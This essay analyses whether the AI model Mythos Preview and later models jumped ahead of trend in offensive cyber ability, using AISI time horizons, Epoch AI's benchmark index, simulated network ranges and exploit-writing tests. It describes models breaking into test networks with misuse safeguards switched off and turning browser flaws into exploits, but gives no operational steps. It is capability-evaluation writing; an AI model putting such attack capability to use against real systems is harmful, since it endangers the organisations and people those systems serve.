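In its one worked example of a cyber horizon, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a little over six months later. Over that period, the horizon would grow from 16 minutes to about 28 minutes if it doubled every eight months, or to about 40 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months.

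Six of the AISI tasks would take an expert at least eight hours, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

AISI could not measure the two models' horizons precisely because the models failed too rarely on long tasks to show the task length at which their success rate drops. If Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was eight hours, it was 12 times the 40 minutes expected from the faster trend line. That is about 3.6 doublings, which would put the model 17 months ahead of that trend and 33 months ahead of the slower one.

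These figures assume that Sonnet 4.5 was on the trend line, and it probably wasn't. AISI fits its trend only to the best models of each period, and in July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* described Sonnet 4.5 as "a sub-cyber-frontier model". A higher starting point makes the lead smaller:

| Trend line in September 2025 | Lead over the 8-month trend | Lead over the 4.7-month trend |
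|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes, as for Sonnet 4.5 | 33 months | 17 months |
| 32 minutes | 25 months | 12 months |
| 64 minutes | 17 months | 7 months |

An eight-hour horizon would be exactly on the 4.7-month trend only if the best models of September 2025 had an 80% horizon of more than three hours. Lyptus measured a horizon of about three hours for the best models five months later, and at only 50% success. Lyptus used different tasks, but its result makes it unlikely that the starting point explains the whole gap. AISI compared the new models with its full fitted line instead of with Sonnet 4.5, and also found that they had "significantly outperformed" the trend.

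The exact doubling time matters much less. When AISI left out each earlier model in turn, its estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Extrapolating from Sonnet 4.5 at those rates gives a task length of 38 to 46 minutes for April 2026. To reach eight hours by then, task length would have had to double about every six weeks.

### How far the measurements can be trusted

Six long tasks are a very small sample. A model that can solve 80% of all eight-hour hacking tasks, and never solves the rest, would have a 26% chance of solving all six tasks picked at random. A model that can solve only 60% of them would have about a 5% chance.

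If Mythos Preview's true success rate on eight-hour tasks was 60%, and its curve was as steep as in the invented example above, its 80% horizon was about two and a half hours. Its lead over the faster trend would be about nine months instead of 17. If the trend line was also twice as high as Sonnet 4.5's result, the lead would be only about four months. These assumptions are pessimistic, because Mythos Preview didn't fail any attempt, but they show that AISI's data are consistent with anything from a modest jump to a very large one. The true lead could also exceed 17 months, since AISI had no tasks longer than 12 hours on which the model might have failed.

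If AISI's experts overestimated the human time for every task by the same factor, the horizons of old and new models would all be too long by that factor, and the lead would not change. Errors in the human times make the lead too large only if the experts overestimated long tasks more than short ones. If the extra overestimate was a factor of two, the lead would shrink by one doubling time. AISI can't rule this out, because it timed only a few people on the six longest tasks.

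The same pattern appears in METR's software data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it had, the doubling time could be biased too.

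Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem in METR's data. Software tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so a small gain in ability can raise a model's time horizon from two minutes to 30. Raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, also a roughly tenfold increase, is much harder. If hacking tasks follow the same pattern, AISI's 4.7-month estimate may partly reflect models' easy progress from two-minute to 30-minute tasks. This would not explain Mythos Preview's result, because most of the increase from 16 minutes to eight hours is above 30 minutes.

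### The limit on tokens

AISI allowed each model 2.5 million tokens per task, which it calls a relatively low limit. It allowed up to 100 million on its cyber ranges. Without the 2.5 million limit, the latest models succeeded so often on the shorter exercises that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

The token limit has a large effect on the results. When Lyptus raised the limit for GPT-5.3 Codex from two million tokens to ten million, the model's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At Lyptus's recent doubling time, that is as much as ten months of progress. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance on AISI's cyber ranges also kept rising with computing power and showed no plateau.

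A fixed token limit can distort the trend in two ways. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, according to AISI, so a low limit probably hides some of their progress. But a limit also favors models that need fewer tokens. GPT-5.5 failed the last of the six long tasks only because it ran out of tokens, and the same may have happened to earlier models on many tasks. Some of the jump in April may therefore have come from greater efficiency on tasks that the February models could have solved with more tokens. Lyptus's 10.5-hour result for GPT-5.3 Codex makes this plausible, although it is based on different tasks and a 50% success rate.

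Efficiency matters to attackers because they have to pay for the tokens. But defenders need results from much larger token budgets to learn whether a model can carry out an attack at all, and AISI's short exercises were too easy to provide those results.

### What AISI had expected

AISI did not present either trend line as a prediction. It wrote that the *Frontier AI Trends Report* "should not be read as a forecast" and described eight months as an "estimated upper bound" on the doubling time, so progress could be faster. In May 2026 it called the exponential curve an imperfect model and "not a future prediction". But AISI uses the trend to help governments prepare, which makes the estimates good evidence of what it thought was happening on each date.

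The February revision therefore suggests that in November AISI did not yet believe horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, since it would then have had little reason to publish an estimate of eight months. By February it had seen that progress was faster, so its staff had less reason to be surprised in April than someone who had read only the December report. Extrapolating from Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon, that reader would have expected Mythos Preview's horizon 33 months later than it arrived, and AISI would have expected it 17 months later.

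Most people outside AISI could not see its estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time until May, when the results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were already in. AISI had made the estimate internally and published it between posts dated 5 and 21 May. In March, outsiders could have used Peters's public estimate of five months, which turned out to be close to AISI's revised figure. But extending Peters's six-minute horizon to April 2026 at that rate gives only about 24 minutes.

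AISI's eight-month trend was too slow, and so was the 4.7-month trend that replaced it. Forecasters who make full use of their evidence should be too high about as often as they are too low, so two errors in the same direction are some evidence that AISI tended to expect too little. The evidence is weak, because if each error was equally likely to go either way, both trends would be too slow a quarter of the time. AISI's surprise in December, when the Astra models solved its hardest cyber range, also suggests that it expected too little.

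AISI never stated how far above its trend line the next model might plausibly fall, so nobody can calculate how unlikely it would have considered Mythos Preview's result in March. The range of 4.1 to 5.0 months measures only how much the estimate depended on any single past model.

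## Trends in a combined index of cyber benchmarks

AISI had no tasks long enough to show where Mythos Preview starts to fail. Epoch AI avoided this problem by combining scores from many cyber benchmarks into one scale of ability. The easier benchmarks separate older models and the harder ones separate newer models, so the scale can cover several years of progress. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on this scale.

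### Why a single benchmark can mislead

A benchmark separates models well only over a limited range of ability. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off that benchmark designers face. If all the questions are similarly hard, the score changes sharply with ability near that level and barely changes elsewhere. If the difficulty varies widely, the score tracks ability over a wider range but is noisier, because there are only a few questions at each level.

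The writer Scott Alexander argued that Mythos Preview's hacking skill came mostly from continuous progress. In an extreme example that the AI blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Mythos #3*, an AI starts with an IQ of 100 and gains one point a year, and a benchmark contains only tasks that require an IQ of 120. The score stays at 0% for twenty years and then jumps to 100%, even though the AI improved at a constant rate.

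Thezvi accepted the arithmetic but added that the tasks above a threshold are sometimes the ones that matter. If a break-in requires a certain level of skill, the danger rises suddenly when a model reaches that level, even if it is exactly on trend.

Near saturation the error goes the other way, and a much better model gains only a few percentage points.

### How the index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies item response theory, a method developed for comparing students who sat different exams. It gives each model a number for its ability and each benchmark a number for its difficulty, much as Epoch AI says chess ratings can cover both players and puzzles. A third number, the slope, measures how quickly scores on a benchmark rise as ability increases. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

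expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the scores alone, without using release dates or computing power. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, because other models' scores connect the benchmarks.

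The index has arbitrary units and no maximum. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A ten-point gain should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. According to Epoch AI, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched.

The same percentage gain can represent very different amounts of progress, depending on a benchmark's slope. On WeirdML, a general benchmark with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, which has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. By the formula, the rise from 66.6% to 83.1% that Newport called incremental would equal about 11 index points on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and about 4 on one with ARC-AGI's. The best models have recently gained 14 points a year on the general index, so the same rise could represent almost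 ten months of progress or less than four.

### The result for Mythos Preview

In June 2026, Epoch AI applied a modified version of this method to about fifteen cyber benchmarks. The best models' scores had risen in a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

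Seven months is within the range that AISI's time horizons suggested, from about four months under pessimistic assumptions to 17 months or more. But the two methods share some data, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if the tests were separate. Epoch AI's index includes AISI's capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges, and two of its easier benchmarks use results from Lyptus.

Whether a seven-month lead is unusual depends on how widely models normally scatter around the trend line. Epoch AI has published a 90% prediction band for its general index, and in April 2026 the top of that band was about four months above the line. If cyber scores scatter about as much, a seven-month lead is outside the normal range, but a three-month lead, the low end of the interval for Mythos Preview, is within it. Cyber scores probably scatter more, because they come from fewer benchmarks.

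### The benchmarks behind the result

Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from four sources:

- ExploitGym gives a model descriptions of 898 real vulnerabilities and asks it to use each one to run code of its own choosing.
- ExploitBench uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It awards partial credit for 16 steps towards full control.
- AISI's cyber ranges count how many steps of a multi-stage attack a model completes.
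- SCONE-Bench, made by Anthropic, contains 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025.

Some benchmark tasks are impossible, and an index that ignored this would underrate the strongest models. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its vulnerabilities allow a model to run its own code, so Epoch AI set the ceiling at 65% and counted that as a perfect score. By that measure, a model that succeeds on half of all tasks has solved about 77% of the possible ones. The results were much the same with any ceiling of 50% or more.

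In CyberGym, models must trigger a crash using a described vulnerability. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague, so it set the maximum achievable score at 95%. It suspects the true maximum is lower, because the instructions don't make clear that a crash caused by a different flaw won't count. If so, CyberGym would be close to saturated and of little use for measuring how much better Mythos Preview is than its predecessors.

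The index also omits a result that would favor Mythos Preview. The model completed AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it. Epoch AI left this result out because AISI had not published the average number of steps.

The data may also favour the model because many scores came from AI companies, which can choose what to publish. Epoch AI reduces this problem in the general index by running tests itself, but for the cyber index it relied heavily on companies' reports and on numbers read from their charts. Mythos Preview's 100% on SCONE-Bench is based on Anthropic's remark that the model exploited every vulnerability tested.

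The benchmarks also count successes differently. SCONE-Bench gives credit if any of eight attempts works, while most of the others average single attempts. The index's adjustment for difficulty accounts for much of this difference, because a more generous rule mostly makes a benchmark easier for every model.

Most of these tests measure exploit writing and one measures defence, so the seven-month estimate is only weak evidence about finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code. The closest is an internal Anthropic test in which models must find vulnerabilities and then exploit them, with a crash as the lowest level of success. Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released seven weeks later.

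Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This rise is hard to interpret because spending on searches also increased.

### Two versions of Mythos Preview

Some people who judged GPT-5.5 to be as good as Mythos Preview relied on scores from the early Mythos checkpoint. In Epoch AI's index, that checkpoint is very close to GPT-5.5, while the April version, which Anthropic's partners received, is well above GPT-5.5.

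According to Thezvi's summary of AISI's first results, Mythos Preview finished one of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", in three of ten attempts and got stuck on another, "Cooling Tower". The April version later completed "Cooling Tower".

The gap existed even for the April version, but saturated benchmarks did not show it. It became visible when ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out, because they left more room for the stronger model to score higher. The claim that the two models were equal was therefore reasonable on the evidence available in April, but out of date by June.

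### Whether the jump was specific to hacking

A model that improves at everything will also improve at hacking. Anthropic tested for a general jump with its own version of Epoch AI's index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to the online reference page *Epoch AI*. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page in the same collection, describes how Anthropic fitted one straight line to models before a chosen point and another to models after it, then compared the slopes. The earlier models lay close to a line, and Mythos Preview was clearly above it.

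Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from AI. It based this on interviews with the staff involved, but conceded that it could not share the details publicly. Thezvi pointed to the size of Mythos Preview, which is larger than Anthropic's Opus models, and said Anthropic had learned how to train a model that large usefully. In this account, the model is on trend for its size and date, but being able to increase size again is a break from the trend.

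Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, gave a different explanation, according to thezvi's summary. He converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale and found that Mythos Preview broke the trend for Claude models but not the trend across all companies, because Claude had moved from well behind OpenAI's models to slightly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed that this analysis was meaningful. The conversion is fragile because few results link Anthropic's internal benchmarks to the public ones.

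Thezvi thought the comparison was meaningful but that Claude models should be compared with earlier Claude models. If Claude models tend to score lower on this index than their ability would suggest, Mythos Preview should too, so a score without that shortfall is a real departure from the Claude trend. Forecasts of Anthropic's next model need the Claude trend, and forecasts of the best model from any company need the wider one.

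Epoch AI's public scores allow a partial check of Naam's argument. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, scored 4 points below the best model of the time. Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 were each about 3 points behind. Opus 4.6 was about 1 point behind in February 2026, so much of the gap had closed before Mythos Preview.

The public index has no general score for Mythos Preview. The nearest substitute is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on the same day as Mythos 5 and which scored 162.5. If Mythos Preview was already that capable in April, it was about three months ahead of both the trend line through all companies' best models up to March and the line through Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. A general jump of that size would explain less than half of the seven-month lead in hacking. However, using Fable 5's score for Mythos Preview is a guess, and Epoch AI's interval for the hacking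 lead includes three months.

OpenAI's models also suggest that hacking improved more than general ability that spring. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes the current cyber index, which adds 34 cyber benchmarks and uses a scale comparable to the general one. A model with a higher cyber score than general score is better at hacking than its other results would suggest. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report the cyber scores:

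| Model | Release | Cyber index | General index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 | 156 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 | 159 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 | no score |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 171 | 169 |

GPT-5.4 scored about the same on both scales, while GPT-5.5 scored about 3 points higher on the hacking scale, a gap equal to two or three months of progress. The gap is small enough to be partly noise, since Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

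### How the dates change the answer

Epoch AI started its cyber trend in early 2025. AISI and Lyptus both found slower progress before then, so an earlier start would probably flatten the line and increase Mythos Preview's lead over it. The table shows how much the starting date can matter for the general index, for which Epoch AI has published every score. The lines are fitted to models released up to March 2026 that set a new record on release, using Epoch AI's scores as of September.

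| Start of the trend | Points gained per year | Lead of GPT-5.5 Pro | Lead of Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 13.2 | 2.9 months | 2.1 months |
| September 2024 | 13.4 | 2.1 months | 1.2 months |
| August 2025 | 15.4 | 1.3 months | 0.4 months |

Moving the start of the data by more than two years changes each lead by less than two months. The end date matters far more. The best models gained only 6 points a year before companies released reasoning models in late 2024, and extending that older trend to April 2026 puts GPT-5.5 Pro almost three years ahead of it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, presents detecting such accelerations as one of its uses. By April 2026, this acceleration had begun about eighteen months earlier.

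Dating a model one month earlier puts it one month further ahead of trend. Epoch AI dated the April version of Mythos Preview by its restricted release. If the early checkpoint in the index was the version that Anthropic's staff had from 24 February, it matched GPT-5.5 two months before GPT-5.5 came out, so it was about five months ahead of trend.

Counting only publicly available models excludes Mythos Preview, which leaves GPT-5.5's three-month lead as the largest that spring. Dating instead by Mythos 5, a modestly better model released on 9 June, gives a lead of a little over five months.

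A fair comparison dates every model the same way. Most earlier models in the trend are dated by their public release, though their developers had used them internally for some time before. Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview without preparing it for general release, so its date may be early compared with the others. If that preparation would have taken two months, the difference in dating accounts for two of the seven months.

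Attackers who want a model that no company can monitor have to wait for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best of these, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. It scored 160 on the cyber index, just below GPT-5.5.

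### After Mythos Preview

GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 171 on the cyber index. GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points higher than Mythos Preview had five months earlier, a gain of 14 to 15 points a year. This was an ordinary rate of progress, since Epoch AI scales the cyber index to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, about 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra was about as far ahead of the old trend line as Mythos Preview had been.

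That pattern fits a single jump followed by growth at the old rate. In the spring, AISI left open whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 marked a new, faster trend. These scores suggest they didn't, but the evidence is weak because it depends on two models and Epoch AI changed the set of benchmarks after June. Because of its scaling, the index can show only one-off jumps, not whether hacking ability grows faster than general ability in the long run.

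Individual tests can show larger jumps than the combined index. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, Irregular's test on real systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier, solved 34. But both models are OpenAI's, so GPT-6 Astra may not be as far ahead of other companies' models.

GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the four tests behind Mythos Preview's lead. It scored 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The new tasks may be harder, but models may also have seen descriptions of the old vulnerabilities during training. If newer models had seen more of them, part of the measured progress on such tests would come from memory.

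The choice of subject can also change how a model is judged. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported scores of 166 on the general index, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering when the model came out. The six-point gap between the two subjects equals about five months of general progress. By late October the model's general score had risen to 169. Claude Fable 5.1 gained two points over the same weeks, so some of that increase may have come from a shift in the whole scale. Either way, an estimate made soon after a release can move by two months or more without any change in the model.

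General ability moved further above its trend in November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, about five months ahead of the line Epoch AI had fitted to models released up to June and at the top of its 90% band. A switch to a new statistical method moved scores by about one point on average, so it explains little of the gap. Epoch AI raised the possibility that AI was speeding up AI research, but cautioned that Fable 5.2's score was a single data point.

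## Tests that went from failure to success

Epoch AI's index put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend, but some of the tests behind that figure suggest a much sharper jump when viewed individually. Before April 2026, no model had finished AISI's simulated attack on a company network. By May, one model was finishing it in most of its attempts. In December, AISI reported that one OpenAI model had failed every attempt at its hardest range, while the next had succeeded every time. How sharp a break these results represent depends partly on how the testers score them.

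### AISI's first two ranges

In AISI's "The Last Ones", a model starts with access to one part of a simulated company network and must reach a protected database. The network has about 20 machines in four sections. "Cooling Tower" is shorter, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

Claude Opus 4.6, the best model before April, completed "The Last Ones" in none of its ten attempts. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed it in three of ten. That checkpoint never finished "Cooling Tower", but it got stuck on the network's ordinary office computers, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. GPT-5.5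 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten.

Both networks were easy targets by real-world standards because they had no defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but that the test could not show how it would perform against well-defended ones.

Ten attempts is also a small number. If Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos checkpoint were equally capable, all three successes in their twenty attempts would have gone to Mythos by chance about one time in ten. Mythos Preview also completed more of the 32 steps on average, 22 compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, which strengthens the evidence for a real difference.

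### Why all-or-nothing scores exaggerate jumps

Scott Alexander's example of a test that only an AI with an IQ of 120 can pass has a single threshold. A cyber range has many smaller ones in a row, and a model that fails at any of them fails the whole attack. If a model has the same chance p of getting past each of 32 steps, its chance of completing all of them is p³². Small changes in p then have large effects:

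| Success rate per step | Attempts completed | Chance of at least one completion in ten attempts | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 29% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 88% | 15.3 |
| 97.5% | 44% | 99.7% | 21.7 |
| 98.5% | 62% | almost 100% | 25.2 |

The first three rows show steady progress, since the failure rate per step halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. Someone who looked only at completed attempts would see models go from almost never succeeding to succeeding nearly half the time. Headlines about the first model to complete a range exaggerate the progress even more, because they depend on a single success in ten attempts.

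The average number of steps is a better guide to the pace of progress. AISI reported in July that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, stalled at around step 11 on average, about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. That suggests the average rose from roughly 11 steps in November to 16 in February with Opus 4.6 and 22 in April with the first Mythos checkpoint. The best models had gained about two steps a month over the winter, and continuing at that pace would have brought the average to 20 in April. On this measure, the first checkpoint was only about a month ahead of the winter trend.

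AISI gave no average for the later checkpoint. The first checkpoint averaged 22 steps overall, so its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. If the later checkpoint's four failures got equally far, its average was about 26 steps, or three months ahead of the winter pace. This estimate is rough because it relies on two earlier models and one guess. But being three months ahead is much less startling than going from zero completions to six in ten.

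The steps are not equally difficult, though, which limits how much of the jump the arithmetic can explain. If every step had the same chance of failure, a model that averaged 22 steps would complete about 46% of its attempts, and its failed attempts would end after about 13 steps on average. The first Mythos checkpoint completed 30%, and its failures ended at about step 18, not much beyond Opus 4.6's average. So the second half of the attack probably included a hard stretch, and the attempts that got through it often completed the whole attack.

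If a single step is the main obstacle, a model's chance of completing the attack is about the same as its chance of passing that step. A rise from near zero to 60% then reflects a large gain in a particular skill, rather than many small improvements multiplied together. AISI cautioned that its curves can't show why a model stalls. The model may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan.

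The improvement needed at each hurdle also depends on how many separate hurdles there are. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the 32 steps fall into nine milestones. If each milestone is one hurdle, going from 3% of attempts completed to 62% requires the success rate at each to rise from 69% to 95%, a much larger improvement than the rise from 90% to 98.5% in the table. "Cooling Tower" has only seven steps, so small gains at each step explain even less of its first completion.

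Real attempts differ from the formula in two other ways. A model that fails at a step can usually try again until it runs out of tokens, so its success rate per step depends on its token budget. The steps also aren't independent. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces a benchmark of complete attack scenarios, notes that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or recover from their own mistakes. A forecaster who measured each skill separately and multiplied the results would therefore have expected too much of the older models. If Mythos Preview was better mainly at sequencing tasks and recovering from mistakes, tests of individual skills would have given little warning of the improvement.

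### Zero Energy, the hardest range

AISI's next major test, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the American security company SpecterOps helped build the test and the NCSC helped review its security design. AISI made it harder by leaving out the chain of weaknesses that designers had planted in each earlier range for the models to find, so the designers did not know of a way in.

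GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra got in on all 11 of its attempts that ran to the end. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin reports that the fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways, most of which Zorz lists:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- Automatic protection was running on the computers, but no person or AI was watching for an attack or responding to one.
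- AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in a simulated network.
- A setup error in a router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.
- The software did not have the latest security updates. Its patches dated from before September 2026.

The Zero Energy network was also small, with no real employees and none of the cloud services that most organisations use. But it also lacked the old, neglected systems that make many real networks easier to attack, so its simplicity did not help the models in every way.

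The setup error matters most for the claim that the models can break into a hardened network, because it gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. It matters less for the comparison between models, since all three faced the same range and Sol failed despite the easier start. The lack of defenders matters for both the claim and the comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack took 15 hours, which would give a security team a long time to notice it, and nobody has tested whether the Astra models would still succeed against one.

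AISI described the result as evidence of "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026". The size of that advance is hard to measure with Zero Energy alone, because the range had no earlier results and AISI tried only three models, all from OpenAI. Nobody knows whether Mythos 5 could have solved the range in June. Zero Energy has no trend line, so it can't be used to calculate how many months ahead of trend the Astra models were.

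Irregular gave the same two OpenAI models, Sol and GPT-6 Astra, tests with many tasks of varying difficulty. These show a large improvement too, but a less extreme one:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy (AISI) | 0% | 100% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |

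CyScenarioBench also counts only complete attacks, but its scores change more gradually because it averages several scenarios, some of which a weaker model can finish. A single range shows only whether a model is above or below one level of difficulty, and Sol and GPT-6 Astra happened to fall on opposite sides of it. A version of FrontierCyber with only the elite tasks would have shown no progress.

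Using Sol as the earlier model also makes the jump look bigger, because Sol was behind Anthropic's models on CyScenarioBench. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview scored 29% in April and Mythos 5 scored 37% in June. Sol did have the best result on "The Last Ones" in July, ahead of Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Compared with the best earlier CyScenarioBench score from any company, GPT-6 Astra gained 22 percentage points in three months. That is still faster than the gain of 7.5 points between the two Mythos models, released two months apart.

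The Astra models also did things AISI had not seen before on its ranges. They formed hypotheses about how the systems worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The test may explain part of this, because a model that can find a planted weakness has little reason to do original research. But Sol also needed to do original research on Zero Energy, and it did not succeed. The Astra models' behavior is better evidence of a new ability than their success rate, though it comes from AISI's reading of their work rather than a score.

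Zero Energy was saturated the first time AISI used it, so success rates can't distinguish the two Astra models. The median attempt took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. When every attempt succeeds, drops in time and cost may be the only sign that models are still improving.

### Writing exploits

In April's most lopsided comparison, Anthropic tested whether its models could turn Firefox vulnerabilities into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

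Writing an exploit also takes several steps, so the same arithmetic applies. If each model had 500 attempts, Opus 4.6 succeeded 0.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 36%. If an exploit takes ten equally hard steps, the success rate per step rose from 58% to 90%. With five steps, it rose from 33% to 82%. On "The Last Ones", the average numbers of steps completed by Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos checkpoint correspond to success rates per step of about 95% and 98%. All-or-nothing scoring makes the Firefox improvement look bigger, but the improvement per step is still large.

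The test has weaknesses. It covers a single program, and Anthropic designed it, ran it and chose to publish the results. The 181 successes are successful attempts, not separate vulnerabilities. Once a model has worked out how to exploit a flaw, it can do so repeatedly, so a few discoveries could account for most of the total.

Two public benchmarks address some of these doubts. Mythos Preview also made big gains on ExploitGym, which covers more than browsers and counts only complete exploits, and on ExploitBench, which gives partial credit. ExploitGym turns off standard protections, while ExploitBench leaves them on. If Mythos Preview were only slightly better at finishing exploits, partial credit should have removed most of its lead on ExploitBench, but it didn't.

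Epoch AI also cites later tests by Anthropic in which earlier models could rarely get a program to run code of their choosing, while Mythos Preview often could, even with very little information about the vulnerability. These results again come from the developer, but they agree with the public benchmarks. Of the skills people discussed in April, exploit writing has the best evidence of a real jump.

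### Counting vulnerabilities

The most striking evidence on finding vulnerabilities is the rise in serious flaws that Epoch AI counted at 21 organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. It was likely to rise further, because flaws often enter the public records some time after their discovery.

The timing matches the release of Mythos Preview, but also a surge in spending. Anthropic had promised credits to its partners, and OpenAI was funding a similar programme called Daybreak. If organisations searched three times as much in May as in 2025, and each search found as many flaws as before, the count would have tripled without a better model. Only the remaining gain of about 20% per search would then be due to the model.

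Searches usually find less as they go on, because the easy flaws are found first. If three times as much searching kept finding flaws at the same rate, that would therefore already suggest better tools. But the count can't show how much better the tools were, or whether Mythos Preview was responsible. Giving an older model and a newer one the same code and the same budget would help answer this, as would comparing Anthropic's partners with similar companies that had no access to Mythos Preview. Neither comparison is available for the April surge.

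The partners' own reports, which Epoch AI collected, are favourable but mixed on this point. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers, but said the model had not found any entirely new kinds of vulnerability. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said AI had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) in under three weeks, but it was describing the strongest models in general, including OpenAI's. Amazon's cloud division did say Mythos Preview was better than earlier models. Anthropic had given all three companies early access, and none reported a test with equal budgets.

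Aisle's experiment is the main evidence that older or weaker models could have found the same flaws, but it tested only whether they recognised a flaw in code they were given. Searching a whole program is much harder because of false alarms. Suppose a program has 10,000 sections, one of which contains a serious flaw, and a small model recognises that flaw nine times out of ten but also raises a false alarm for 5% of the sound sections. A search of the whole program would produce about 500 false alarms, and somebody would have to check them all to find the real flaw.

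Aisle showed that part of the skill was already widespread among small, cheap models, but not that these models could have replaced Mythos Preview in a real search. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's gains in this area were probably concentrated in fewer false positives and better judgments of which flaws matter. Its skill at exploits may explain this, since exploiting a suspected flaw proves that it is real.

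The curl report is closer to a fair comparison, because other AI tools had already searched the same code. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability, and the lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems at a more advanced level than the earlier tools. If it were far better at finding flaws, it should have caught some serious ones that the others had missed, provided any were still there. If a library as heavily checked as curl had few serious flaws left, even an excellent tool would find little more than a good one, much like saturation on a benchmark. The maintainers did credit Mythos Preview with few false positives, as did Cloudflare, another of Anthropic's partners.

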